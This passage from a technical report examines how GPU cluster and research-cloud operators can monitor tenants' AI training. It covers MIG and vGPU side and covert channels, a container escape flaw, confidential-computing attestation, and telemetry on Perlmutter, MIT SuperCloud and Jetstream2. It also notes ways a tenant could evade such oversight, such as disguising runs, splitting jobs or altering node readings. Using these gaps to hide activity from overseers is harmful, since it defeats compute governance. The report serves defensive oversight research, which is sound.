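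The last column is inferred from where the driver runs, because operators usually collect utilisation, memory use and power readings through the driver. An operator that plans to rely on a particular reading should check NVIDIA's documentation and test on its own machines that the host can get it.

Passthrough is the arrangement most likely to leave the operator without GPU readings. If the tenant's driver controls the card, any figures the driver supplies come from software that the tenant administers and could alter. The operator may still be able to get readings through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that administrators use to manage a server remotely. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists this controller among the ways a host can reach a GPU's configuration, but that doesn't establish which readings the controller provides,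 or how often.

With the other three arrangements, the host probably keeps its readings, but they are harder to attribute to a particular tenant. If four tenants share a card, its total power draw can't show which of them is training a model. MIT Lincoln Laboratory avoids this problem by giving each user whole nodes.

### Leaks between tenants on one card

NVIDIA describes MIG as hardware-enforced isolation. Two groups of researchers found in 2026 that activity in one partition still affects timing in another. These timing effects can create a side channel, which lets a spy infer something about a neighbour, or a covert channel, which lets two cooperating programs exchange messages that the isolation should block.

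*Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, 2026) examined how MIG divides the cache. It confirmed that a tenant could not push a neighbour's data out of the neighbour's share. But it found that memory barriers, which make a program's memory operations take effect in order, also slowed certain memory reads in other partitions.

On the H100 and H200, the GPU issues these barriers whenever a program launches a new routine on it, so a spy can detect the rhythm of a neighbour's launches. Language models have recognisable rhythms, which the researchers used to identify the model a neighbour was running. Their average F1 score (an accuracy measure that counts both misses and false alarms) was 94 per cent. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from GPT-Neo, a small model with 1.3 billion weights, they also worked out the exact number of tokens 97 per cent of the time.

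That precision requires a model that answers one request at a time. Other tenants on the card add noise, which reduced the covert channel's capacity in the researchers' tests but did not eliminate it. On the older A100 and A30, launching a routine produced no barrier, so these side-channel attacks failed, but cooperating programs could still exchange messages.

NVIDIA acknowledged the report in July 2025 and asked the researchers to wait three months before publishing. It gave no details of any planned fix for the H100 generation. It said its newer Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions more strongly and so weaken the signal, but the researchers did not test any.

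Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, studied the GH200, the superchip in Isambard-AI. Its GPU can work directly on data in the processor's memory. Counters on the GPU record how often it reads each 2-megabyte region of that memory, and after 256 accesses the driver moves the data in use to the GPU's own memory, which the GPU can reach faster. The researchers found that the GPU has 256 of these counters, shared by all MIG partitions. A busy tenant can therefore displace a neighbour's counter, and the neighbour can detect this because its data hasn't moved. The partitions also share the driver, so one tenant's requests can delay another's, which creates a separate leak.

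The researchers could use the counters to tell which of ten test programs a neighbour was running about 94 per cent of the time. They had first altered those programs to keep their data in CPU memory, so the result may not apply to programs that use GPU memory from the start. Delays in the driver let them distinguish between language models with roughly 90 per cent accuracy or better. They also estimated how many tokens a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, though they collected data for only 20 prompts. The same delays revealed something about tenants who used only the CPU.

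NVIDIA acknowledged these findings too but said it did not consider them a security issue. It called the leak coarse and said that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack doesn't require tenants to share NVLink, and that tenants on different superchips in one server could still affect each other through a common driver. An Isambard-AI job that has whole nodes to itself avoids both problems, because no other tenant uses its superchips or its driver.

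Virtual GPUs leak in a different way. Their tenants take turns, but the translation buffers keep some of their contents from one turn to the next. Jin and colleagues used this leak on an A10, a card that cloud companies commonly divide this way, to identify which web pages a virtual desktop user was visiting, with up to 91 per cent accuracy. NVIDIA decided that this was not a bug, though it said newer designs would isolate the buffers better.

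These leaks are coarse, as NVIDIA says. None of the three groups recovered a neighbour's weights, data or prompts, and the language-model attacks targeted models answering requests, not models in training. Training may be more exposed to earlier attacks that monitor congestion on the PCIe bus, which MIG leaves shared. Gu, Levine and colleagues point to these attacks and note that training moves a lot of data across the bus.

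The covert channels are also too slow to carry a large model. The faster of the two basic channels on the GH200 carried about 8,500 bits per second. At that rate, a model with one billion weights, at two bytes each, would take about 22 days to send, but a 256-bit encryption key would take about 0.03 seconds. A trusted research environment that blocks every network route out could still leak a key, or a short extract from a patient's record, if a program inside it shared a GPU with a cooperating program outside. FRIDGE's design avoids this by reserving whole nodes for each tenancy.

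Sharing a card can also let one tenant interrupt another's work. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24197* (2026) records a flaw in the NVIDIA driver software that manages MIG partitions. The flaw could corrupt data or hang the system while someone was rearranging the partitions. The entry rates its severity at 6.5 out of 10 and lists the driver releases that fix it. A training run on a corrupted partition could lose hours of work done since its last checkpoint.

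### The Container Toolkit flaw

In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in its Container Toolkit that could give one tenant far more than hints about another. The toolkit connects containers to the host's GPUs and drivers, and the flaw affected it on every platform, regardless of GPU model.

Part of the toolkit runs with administrator rights on the host while a container starts. Wiz, the security company whose researchers found the flaw, explains in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious container image could take control of that part and gain full control of the host. On a cloud service where customers bring their own containers, the attacker could then have read, stolen or changed the data and models of every other customer on the machine. MIG would have been little help, because the attacker would have controlled the system that sets up the partitions.

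Wiz's researchers reported the flaw in May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. NVIDIA published a bulletin and corrected software on 15 July. It rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 and advised operators to install version 1.17.8, or to turn off the vulnerable start-up step if they couldn't update. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) passed the bulletin on to French universities and research bodies on 17 July. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that listed no exploitation as of 18 July.

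This flaw was more serious for an operator than the timing leaks, because an attacker with full control of a node could also have tampered with the software that collects readings there. The operator would have lost both the separation between tenants and its trust in that node's records. Wiz, which had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit the year before, advises operators to add at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, rather than rely on containers alone. A tenant who breaks out of a container inside a virtual machine reaches only their own operating system, though the operator sees as little of the tenant's work as on any research cloud.

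### Confidential computing and attestation

In all of these arrangements, a determined host can still read a tenant's data. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. On NVIDIA's hardware, it pairs a GPU in a special mode with a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the host doesn't have.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues reconstructed how the system works on an H100. Its designers assume that an attacker may control the host's operating system and hypervisor, and may intercept or alter traffic on the PCIe bus. In outline, a protected session works like this:

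1. As the GPU starts, a security processor on the card checks NVIDIA's signatures on the card's firmware, its built-in software.
2. The driver in the confidential virtual machine and the GPU agree on a secret and derive encryption keys from it.
3. The GPU sets aside a protected region of its memory and blocks the host's access to it.
4. The GPU produces an attestation report, a signed statement about itself, which the tenant can check before sending anything sensitive.
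5. The virtual machine encrypts code and data before they cross the bus, and the GPU decrypts them on arrival.

The GPU has to compute on unencrypted data, so it protects that data by blocking access to the card's memory. The design doesn't cover attackers who open the chip and probe its wiring. It also doesn't cover denial of service, so the host can still shut down a protected job that it can't read.

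Attestation relies on a unique, permanent key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacture. Only a security processor on the card can use this key. The card signs its attestation report with a second key, which it derives from the identities built into the chip. Anyone who receives the report can follow a chain of certificates to check that it came from a genuine NVIDIA GPU. The CPU has a separate attestation system for the confidential virtual machine.

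Outsiders can check the signature on an attestation report, but they can't inspect most of the system that produces it. NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers, but much of the rest, including the firmware on the card, is closed. Gu, Valdez and colleagues had to infer what the card's internal processors do by intercepting messages to them and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents. They couldn't establish which of two processors produces the report, because a talk at an NVIDIA conference named one and the patents named the other. They think this doesn't matter for security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the card. But an auditor who accepts a report is still trusting that NVIDIA's firmware does what the company claims.

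Confidential computing was also slow to support large training jobs and shared cards. The test machine that Gu, Valdez and colleagues used could protect only one GPU at a time. According to Gu, Levine and colleagues, NVIDIA released a driver that could protect several GPUs in February 2025, but had not released one that combined confidential computing with MIG when they wrote. They therefore couldn't test whether their timing leak persists in that combination, which NVIDIA documents as protected against cache attacks.

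### What the operator loses and what attestation can replace

Under a confidential tenancy, the operator can no longer inspect the tenant's memory, list its programs or open its checkpoints. It still knows which GPUs the tenant holds and for how long, so it can calculate an upper limit on the computation. It can also measure the server's power draw and the volume of network traffic, but experiments are needed to establish whether these readings are enough to recognise training. The planned successor to FRIDGE would put Bristol in this position.

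Attestation could restore some of that evidence without relying on the operator's honesty. This would help when a developer runs its own cluster and an outside auditor has no reason to take its word. The auditor could request a fresh attestation report and confirm that the developer's job was running on a genuine GPU in confidential mode.

The GPU's report describes only the device, and a properly working device can still train a forbidden model. To learn about the job, the auditor would also need the virtual machine's report, which can identify the software the machine started with. That wouldn't be enough if the tenant could install another program later. The developer and auditor would have to agree on a fixed software image that contained the training program, prevented anything else from running and kept a record of what it did. Research code changes daily, so many teams would find this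 hard to accept for ordinary work. It is more realistic for a single large run whose code the team has already settled.

Attestation also provides no evidence about GPUs that never produce a report. A developer could submit flawless reports for 1,000 GPUs and train something else on another 1,000. The auditor would still need an independent count of the hardware, the kind of record operators and their schedulers keep.

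Defences against spying tenants create a similar conflict. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that operators could detect some attacks with the GPU's performance counters, which record activity such as memory requests, but MIG divides these counters between partitions. They suggest monitoring all partitions from the host instead. This might let the operator catch one tenant spying on another, and would also reveal more about what every tenant was running. Gu, Levine and colleagues observe that security-sensitive systems disable NVIDIA's profiling tool, which reads such counters, because a spy could use it too. An operator that disables the tool to protect tenants loses some of its own evidence. If it wants attestation reports instead, it has to make them a condition of access before the job starts, because it can't produce them itself afterwards.

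## What operators see of jobs on Perlmutter and MIT SuperCloud

Perlmutter is a US Department of Energy supercomputer for open science, run by the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center in Berkeley, California. It has 1,792 nodes with four NVIDIA A100 GPUs each. Every job gets whole nodes, so a researcher who asks for one GPU gets all four in the node. The operator can therefore attribute each GPU reading to one job, which is difficult when several tenants share a GPU. These readings can reveal a good deal about a job without the operator opening the tenant's files.

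### How Perlmutter matches readings to jobs

Perlmutter collects its readings with the Lightweight Distributed Metric Service (LDMS). On each node, a small program called a sampler reads hardware counters at fixed intervals. Programs called aggregators fetch these samples from many nodes and store them. One LDMS plugin gets GPU readings from NVIDIA's management software, and another reads the counters on the Slingshot network cards.

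*Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) analyses the GPU readings from 1 March to 1 April 2025. Every ten seconds, LDMS recorded how busy each GPU was, which of its arithmetic units were working and how much of its memory was in use. It also recorded energy, temperature and traffic over NVLink and PCIe. Only administrators can change the ten-second interval.

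Each sample has a time, a node and a GPU number, but no job number. Slurm records each job's number, nodes, and start and end times, so the researchers matched samples to jobs by time and node. For example, if Slurm shows that job 500 held node 12 from 13:00 to 16:00, a reading at 14:05 that a GPU on node 12 was 80 per cent busy belongs to job 500.

They then removed records that would have distorted a study of efficiency: jobs from staff accounts, jobs shorter than three minutes, jobs that hardly used their GPUs, and samples that matched no job. This left 75,703 jobs. Someone looking for misuse would want to keep some of these records. A GPU that is busy while Slurm shows no job on its node may mean somebody has bypassed the scheduler. A search that skips staff accounts would miss an administrator who trains a private model.

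Network readings are more frequent. Cankur's *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (2026) uses readings taken once per second during two one-month periods in 2025. The counters keep running totals of the packets each network card has sent and received, and of pauses, retransmissions and errors. Subtracting one packet total from the next gives the traffic in that second. The counters don't record what a packet contained or where it went.

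Cankur used the traffic to predict which jobs would run unusually slowly. The method compared each job with earlier jobs that had the same program name and launch settings. For many jobs, about eight minutes of early traffic was enough to make a prediction. Under one definition of a slow run, the predictions reached an F1 score of at least 0.95 in 9 of 15 groups of similar jobs.

### What a month of GPU readings showed

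Cankur and colleagues found that 85 per cent of jobs on Perlmutter used a single node, for about 55 minutes on average. Most sizes of multi-node job averaged about two hours, and the queue limits all jobs to 48 hours. Using only the scheduler's records, operators could easily notice a training run that filled sixteen nodes for two days.

The GPU counters also show what type of arithmetic a job uses. Scientific simulations often need 64-bit numbers, and 44 per cent of jobs used only the GPU's 64-bit units. Neural networks usually train on less precise numbers and rely on tensor cores, units that multiply matrices. About 10 per cent of jobs used tensor cores without appreciable use of the 64-bit units. An overseer looking for training could reasonably start with this group, but some of these jobs may not be training, because other programs also multiply matrices and finished models use tensor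 cores to answer requests.

The same counters can improve on the scheduler's upper limit for computation. Cankur and colleagues estimated the rate of computation by multiplying the fraction of time a unit was active by its maximum speed. Extended to a whole job, this gives

$$C \approx a \times P \times n \times t ,$$

where $C$ is the total in FLOP, $a$ the average activity of the tensor cores, $P$ their maximum speed, $n$ the number of GPUs and $t$ the time in seconds. An A100's tensor cores perform at most about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. A job that holds 64 of these GPUs for 48 hours therefore has a ceiling of about $3.4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP. If its tensor cores were active 40 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$.

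$P$ is the weak point because the tensor counter doesn't show the number format. The same tensor cores are sixteen times slower on 64-bit numbers, so one activity reading can correspond to very different totals. The researchers used the method to find out what limits each job's speed, not to measure training runs.

That analysis found that 81 per cent of jobs were memory-bound, which means they spent much of their time waiting for data from the GPU's memory. These jobs tended to use more energy per GPU-hour than jobs limited by arithmetic. Average power also correlated with how busy the GPUs were, with a coefficient of 0.78. An overseer with only power readings could therefore tell that a GPU was working, but could badly misjudge how much arithmetic it did.

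Many users leave their GPUs idle, so the GPU-hours a scheduler records can greatly overstate how much computation took place. On Perlmutter, 12 per cent of four-GPU jobs never used three of the four. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, Weakley, Michael and colleagues found that 53 per cent of the 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs at Indiana University between July 2020 and March 2023 did not use them at all. They suggest that new users learning the system may explain part of this.

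Steadiness is another possible sign of training. Cankur's thesis includes an older set of 345,154 Perlmutter jobs from August to December 2023, and scores how unevenly each GPU worked over time:

$$I = 1 - \frac{\text{average activity}}{\text{highest activity}} .$$

The score measures how unevenly a GPU is used over time. A GPU that runs at a constant 90 per cent scores 0, while one that runs at 90 per cent for an hour and then idles for nine hours scores 0.9. A job's score is that of its highest-scoring GPU. Machine-learning jobs clustered around 0.2 and other jobs around 0.9.

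This comparison depends on knowing which jobs were machine learning, which Cankur could identify only roughly. Cankur counted a job as machine learning if the command that submitted it contained any of 18 keywords, such as "training", "bert" or "detection". This picked out 2.62 per cent of the jobs. Cankur acknowledges errors in both directions. A physicist's particle-detection program would be counted, while a language model started by a file called "run.sh" might not be, so a tenant could avoid being counted by renaming a file.

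### Recognising neural networks on MIT SuperCloud

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory had earlier tried to recognise programs from their readings alone. Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021), in *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, released logs from a cluster with 224 GPU nodes, each with two NVIDIA V100s. They hoped others would use the data to predict failures, improve scheduling and save power. A minor aim was to detect policy violations, such as cryptocurrency mining and password cracking.

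The dataset contains scheduler records, GPU readings taken every tenth of a second, processor readings taken every ten seconds, and logs from the shared file system. A collection script runs from the start of each job to its end. Each node keeps the readings on its own disk until the job ends so that collection doesn't slow down the shared storage. But a tenant who gained control of the node could alter the readings before they reached central storage.

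Matching readings to jobs also took more work on MIT SuperCloud than on Perlmutter. Two users sometimes shared a node, with one GPU each. NVIDIA's monitoring tool doesn't track the scheduler's jobs, so Samsi and colleagues had to add the job number to each GPU's readings themselves.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) turned part of this data into a public contest, described in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*. By then the dataset exceeded 2 TB. About 2 GB of it came from 3,430 jobs that the researchers had run and labelled themselves. Each job trained a neural network from one of ten families. Four families process images, two process language and four process graphs, such as the atoms and bonds in a molecule. Variants within the families bring the total to 26 classes.

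Contestants get about 60 seconds of readings from one GPU and have to name the class. Seven sensors supply the readings, which cover how busy the GPU and its memory are, free and used memory, two temperatures and power draw. The minute comes from the start of the job, the middle or a random point. Tang and colleagues published these baseline accuracies for others to beat:

| Method | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
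|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote), using how the sensors vary together | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest, using a compressed copy of all the readings | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| Support vector machine (which draws boundaries between classes), using a compressed copy | 82.1% | 80.8% | 75.3–76.8% |
| LSTM (a neural network for sequences), using the readings in order | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

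The best-scoring method reduced each minute of sensor data to only 28 numbers, which describe how each of the seven sensors varies and how each pair varies together. No class contained more than about 7 per cent of the jobs, so guessing would probably have scored far lower. Most methods did worst on the first minute of a job. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because loading and preparing data looks much the same whichever network the job then runs.

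These scores probably overstate what an operator could achieve on ordinary jobs. The 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 GPU recordings, because many jobs used several GPUs. Tang and colleagues don't say whether they kept all the recordings from one job together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, a classifier could have scored well partly because some test recordings came from the same jobs as its training data.

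The contest task was also narrower than an overseer's. Every labelled job trained a neural network from a known list, so a classifier never had to distinguish training from a weather simulation or flag a kind of job it had not seen before. Tang and colleagues planned to add other scientific programs later. The labelled jobs used standard programs and public data, and nobody was trying to disguise them.

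Some later tools use broader categories. KempnerPulse, a dashboard from Harvard University's Kempner Institute, uses fixed rules to sort each GPU into one of 12 categories, according to the institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*. If the tensor cores are active at least 50 per cent of the time and the GPU's main processing units at least 60 per cent, the dashboard displays "tensor-heavy compute". An operator can understand and check such a rule more easily than a random forest. But the category covers both training and large-scale inference (running a finished model to answer requests), so an overseer can't use it to tell whether anyone is building a new model.

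### What each record can answer

Indiana's operators use XALT, a tool that records which applications jobs run. They combine its records with the project descriptions that researchers submit when they apply for computer time. They can then sort jobs into types, such as deep learning and simulation, and compare how well each type uses its GPUs.

A size limit can cut short their GPU record. When a job ends, a script reads a list of processes from each GPU and copies it into a comment field in Slurm's database. The field holds 65,535 characters, enough for roughly 400 processes at the length shown in the paper's sample, and the database cuts off anything longer. Very few jobs had reached the limit when Weakley and colleagues wrote, but long jobs on many GPUs are the most likely to reach it, and those are the jobs an overseer of AI training would most want to examine.

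The table lists the five kinds of record. An operator needs several at once, but on a research cloud such as Jetstream2 it would lack most of them.

| Record | Example | What an overseer can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | Slurm on Perlmutter, MIT SuperCloud and Indiana's clusters | The account, nodes, times and resources; often the program's name and launch command | Whether the GPUs did any work; what the named program does |
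| GPU counters | Perlmutter, every 10 seconds; MIT SuperCloud, every 0.1 seconds | When each GPU was busy; memory use; power or energy; on Perlmutter, the type of arithmetic | Whether a model was training or answering requests; what data it used |
| Network counters | Perlmutter, every second | How many packets each node sent and received, and when | The contents and destination of the packets |
| File-system log | MIT SuperCloud's log of file operations, plus each job's reads and writes every 10 seconds | When programs open, rename and delete files; how much a job writes | What the files contain |
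| Record of loaded software | XALT at Indiana | Which applications a job ran | What the researcher used them for |

### A training job seen from outside

Suppose a tenant trains the one-billion-weight model from the earlier example on sixteen Perlmutter nodes, and the operator has both Perlmutter's network counters and MIT SuperCloud's file-system records. The numbers in this hypothetical case are calculated, not measured on a real machine.

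Each training step takes four seconds. The GPUs spend most of that time calculating, then exchange their 2-gigabyte gradients. In a ring of sixteen nodes, each node sends about 3.75 gigabytes per step. If each node's four network cards share the load at 200 gigabits per second each, the exchange takes about 0.04 seconds. In the one-second readings, all sixteen nodes would show a burst of traffic about every fourth reading and very little in between.

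The program saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. For each weight, it stores three 32-bit numbers: the weight itself and two values that a common type of optimiser keeps. At 12 bytes per weight, the checkpoint is 12 gigabytes. The file-system log shows a program opening a new file every half hour, 96 times over 48 hours, and the job's write total rises by 12 gigabytes each time.

Perlmutter's queue then ends the job. If the same account soon starts another job that reads 12 gigabytes and settles into the same four-second rhythm, the operator has good reason to think the tenant resumed the run from its last checkpoint. The operator should add the two jobs together to estimate the run's full size.

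The traffic and the files also give two separate estimates of the model's size. A node in a sixteen-node ring sends 1.875 times the size of the gradient, so 3.75 gigabytes implies a gradient of 2 gigabytes, or one billion weights at two bytes each. The checkpoint also implies one billion weights, at 12 bytes each. A simulation would match both figures only by coincidence. But the estimates depend on assumptions about number formats and the training method, so a mismatch wouldn't rule out training. The network counters count packets, so the operator would also need to know the usual packet size to calculate the gigabytes.

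Bursts may be harder to see in real traffic. If each step took half a second, every one-second reading would cover two exchanges, and the traffic would look steady. Software that sends parts of the gradient while the GPUs are still calculating the rest would make the bursts even harder to distinguish. The GPU readings, taken every ten seconds, are too infrequent to show even the four-second steps.

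Simulations can produce traffic similar to that of neural network training. To check the slowdown predictions separately, Cankur ran known programs on 64 Perlmutter nodes, 945 times in total. Some of the programs trained neural networks, and others were conventional scientific programs. AMG2023, which solves large systems of equations, spends most of its time on "all-reduce", the operation that also averages gradients. PSDNS, which simulates turbulence, relies on another exchange that is also used in training some large language models. The GPU counters would help distinguish simulations from training, because heavy use of the 64-bit units suggests a simulation, while heavy use of tensor cores without the 64-bit units suggests a neural network.

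### Limits and rules for access

The people who built these systems mostly wanted to waste less hardware. Cankur and colleagues found that 55 per cent of the jobs that requested GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory never used more than half of it. They suggest that the system could check a user's recent jobs and recommend, but not require, a smaller GPU. This works because both the user and the operator gain from a shorter queue. A tenant hiding a training run has the opposite incentive and could add useless arithmetic, change the timing of checkpoints or imitate another program. None of these studies tested such disguises.

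Even with accurate readings, an overseer can't tell what a job is for. Training a model on protein sequences could produce almost the same GPU activity, network bursts and checkpoints as training one on instructions for breaking into computers. The overseer also can't tell from the readings what a finished model can do, since that depends on its data and on whether the training worked. The overseer can use the records to decide which jobs to ask about, then request the code, a description of the data and test results from the tenant.

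The records still need protection. Before a research group publishes anything, a competitor could learn from them that the group has begun training a large model, roughly how large it is and how often the group has had to start again. Cankur notes that privacy rules often prevent access to detailed job information, which is one reason the slowdown predictions used little more than program names, launch settings and traffic.

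Samsi and colleagues removed job names and working directories before they released their data. They replaced job numbers, user IDs and node names with scrambled codes, consistently enough that researchers could still link a job's records. Anyone who downloads the data must accept a use agreement. But the scheduler records include jobs' start and end times, so somebody who knows when a colleague ran an unusual job might still find it. The measures also make the data less useful for oversight, because an overseer often needs the names they remove.

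The operator's staff need users' real names to investigate a job. The operator could let most staff see only totals for the whole machine, require a stated reason for looking up a particular user, and log each lookup. An outside auditor could start with records in which codes replace users' names, and ask for a name only when a job met criteria agreed in advance.

How long to keep readings is harder to decide because detailed readings take up so much space. If all of Perlmutter's 7,168 GPUs were busy, the 14 GPU measurements in the 2025 study would produce almost 900 million values a day. MIT SuperCloud also summarizes each job's processor, memory and file readings, keeping only the minimum, maximum and average in the summary. Such a summary would show roughly how much the hypothetical job wrote to storage, but not that it wrote 12 gigabytes every half hour. An operator could delete most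 detailed readings after a few months and keep them longer for jobs above a set number of GPU-hours. It would need to add up the GPU-hours of related jobs before applying the threshold, or a tenant could stay below it by splitting one training run into many short jobs.

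## Jetstream2, a research cloud without a common file system or fast interconnect

Jetstream2 is a research cloud that Indiana University runs with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers at US institutions use it free of charge through ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on research computers. Each tenant gets virtual machines with full administrator rights and controls the software on them, whereas Perlmutter's operator can read every GPU because it administers the software on every node. Jetstream2 also has no central scheduler, no file system that all tenants mount and no InfiniBand. As a result, several of the records that Perlmutter's operator relies on don't exist on Jetstream2, or exist only inside the tenant's virtual machine.

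The design suits people who are new to large computers. *Jetstream2* (Hancock, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) reports that 80 per cent of users of Jetstream, the system's predecessor, had never run a job on any other machine in the NSF's national programme. Many of them wanted to install their own software and keep a service running, which is difficult on a batch cluster.

### Current hardware

ACCESS's *Jetstream2 GPU* lists 122 GPU nodes with NVIDIA A100, H100 or L40S cards. *IndySCC 2025* (Graber, 2025), a briefing for a student computing contest, gives a total of 488 GPUs, or four per node. The original 90 nodes hold 360 A100s, so the remaining 128 GPUs are the newer H100s and L40Ss. ACCESS's *Indiana Jetstream2 GPU* lists the service as in production until 30 September 2027.

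Tenants choose virtual machines from a fixed list of sizes. According to Jetstream2's *Instance Flavors*, the smallest GPU machines get a quarter or half of an A100 as a virtual GPU, and larger ones get whole cards by passthrough. The largest has four H100s with 320 gigabytes of GPU memory in total. A tenant who wants H100s, L40Ss or several cards has to ask the staff and justify the request. Jetstream2's *GPU Related FAQ* states that all the cards in one virtual machine are on a single node, so a job that needs more than four GPUs has to run on several virtual machines and exchange data over the network.

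That network is Ethernet. According to Jetstream2's network documentation, each GPU host has two 100-gigabit-per-second (Gb/s) links, and the operator sets no lower speed limit for individual virtual machines. For comparison, Google Cloud advertises machines with eight B200 or H200 GPUs and up to 3,600 Gb/s of network bandwidth.

The original Jetstream left out InfiniBand so that the operator could move a virtual machine to another host without stopping it. Hancock and colleagues explain that InfiniBand would have required SR-IOV, which makes one network card appear as several, and that when they designed Jetstream2, the cloud software could not move machines that used SR-IOV. They chose Ethernet adapters that also support a form of RDMA. Even so, Graber tells the student teams that Jetstream2 isn't optimised for fast communication between nodes and doesn't guarantee where it will place their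 machines.

### File systems that projects create themselves

Jetstream2 has no equivalent of the scratch area on a batch cluster, but a project can create shared storage for its own machines through a service called Manila. A tenant requests a file share of a certain size, then mounts it on as many virtual machines as needed (Jetstream2, *Manila*, 2025). Zonca's *Create a Manila share in Exosphere and mount it for all JupyterHub* (2026) explains how to connect one share to every user of a JupyterHub, a server that provides Jupyter to a whole class or research group.

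Projects can also use volumes, which work like a removable disk and attach to one virtual machine at a time, or object storage, which programs reach through web requests. All three are on Ceph, a storage system that spreads data over many servers. The operator runs those servers, so its view of the tenant's files probably depends on which kind of storage the tenant picks:

- A volume reaches the operator as a set of numbered blocks. The tenant's own operating system decides which blocks make up which file, so the file names and access log stay inside the virtual machine.
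- A Manila share is a real file system, and the operator's servers have to handle names, sizes and dates to make it work. The operator could log these. In a set-up like Zonca's, though, the log might show only that the JupyterHub opened a file, without identifying the person.
- Object storage also passes names and sizes to the operator's servers, one object at a time.

Training jobs can hardly avoid this storage. In the format used for the Perlmutter example, a checkpoint of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 84 gigabytes, but the standard system disk on a GPU machine holds only 60. The tenant therefore needs a volume, a share or a larger system disk, all of which count against the project's storage quota. The default quota of 1 terabyte holds eleven such checkpoints, and a project that wants to keep more must request more space.

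Graber points out that even the system disks are on remote storage, so every checkpoint also crosses the operator's network. An operator that measured writes for each virtual machine could see 84 gigabytes leave at regular intervals. As on a batch cluster, the operator couldn't tell from these writes whether the data was a model or a simulation's saved state. It might not be able to open the files either, since a tenant can encrypt a volume from inside the virtual machine.

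### Records inside the tenant's virtual machine

Job scripts are the most obvious loss, because a Jetstream2 user starts training by logging in and running a program, without going through the operator's software. Tenants who want a queue can build a virtual cluster with its own copy of Slurm, and about thirty of these ran on the original Jetstream at various times. These clusters produce the usual Slurm records, but the tenant administers the database and can edit or delete it.

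Hancock and colleagues describe virtual clusters that create worker machines when jobs arrive and destroy them when the jobs finish. The cloud's log of these creations and deletions, which the tenant couldn't alter, would give the operator a useful but rough record of the tenant's job queue. The log wouldn't show when jobs ran on a cluster whose workers stay on all month.

When a virtual machine has whole GPUs through passthrough, only the tenant can monitor their performance, too. In an earlier comparison of ways to share a GPU, this was an inference from where the driver runs, and NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance* confirms it. With virtual GPUs, the host can still get readings, but NVIDIA doesn't support its main data-centre monitoring tool on such hosts and warns that values may be missing or zero. The operator can therefore see more of the GPU use of a student with a quarter of an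 A100 than of a team with four H100s, although the team can do far more computation.

Tenants with a whole GPU can divide it themselves. Jetstream2's FAQ explains how to turn on MIG inside a virtual machine, which would let a project split its GPU among several members. The operator would still see one GPU assigned to one project.

ACCESS lists XALT among the software available on Jetstream2 GPU. Indiana's operators use XALT to record the software loaded on their clusters, but a Jetstream2 tenant can remove it or run programs it doesn't track. It could help a cooperative project document its own work, but an overseer couldn't rely on it to detect misuse.

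### Records the operator keeps

Jetstream2's operator still knows who asked for each machine, because ACCESS requires multifactor login and an active allocation, which is a grant of computer time. Jetstream2 and Chameleon, a similar research cloud, are both managed with software called OpenStack. Argonne National Laboratory publishes records from Chameleon that show what OpenStack can store. Each entry gives a virtual machine's identifier, the user, the project, the physical host, the type of event and its start time.

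These records identify the project more reliably than the person. A tenant can add accounts inside a virtual machine, and those users log in to it directly. Jetstream2's *Security FAQ* also says that everyone on an allocation can reach all of that allocation's machines and storage, and that hiding some of them in the web interface is only a convenience. An investigator might therefore trace a training run to a laboratory but have to ask the laboratory which member started it.

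| Record | On a batch cluster | On Jetstream2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Login and scheduler records, held by the operator | The operator knows who created a machine; the tenant knows who logged in to it |
| Job names and scripts | The operator's scheduler | Only in a scheduler that the tenant runs |
| Running time | Start and end of each job | Start and end of each virtual machine |
| File operations | The shared file system | Inside the virtual machine for volumes; potentially on the operator's servers for shares |
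| Network traffic | Counters on the interconnect's cards | Potentially at the hypervisor and the Ethernet switches |
| GPU activity | The driver on each node | Inside the virtual machine for whole cards; partly on the host for virtual GPUs |

Research cloud operators can keep detailed records of how their systems are used. EGI, a European federation of research computing centres, records hours, memory, storage, and the bytes that enter and leave virtual machines on its clouds. UAB's *RC Cloud metrics*, a planning note from another university, mentions that Jetstream already has a database of readings from across the cloud, and dashboards to display them. However, early telemetry services on the original Jetstream wrote so often that they overwhelmed the disks tenants also used, and the team had to buy separate, faster drives.

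The operator can also find some kinds of misuse without looking inside a machine. According to Hancock and colleagues, network scans and intrusion detection found an average of 72 vulnerable virtual machines a year on the original Jetstream. Reports of suspected break-ins revealed only 14 a year, and intruders had used about 13 of those to mine cryptocurrency. Outsiders mining on hijacked machines are much easier to detect than an authorised researcher training a model that isn't allowed, because a miner usually has to stay in contact with an outside server, whereas a training job can run without one once it has its data.

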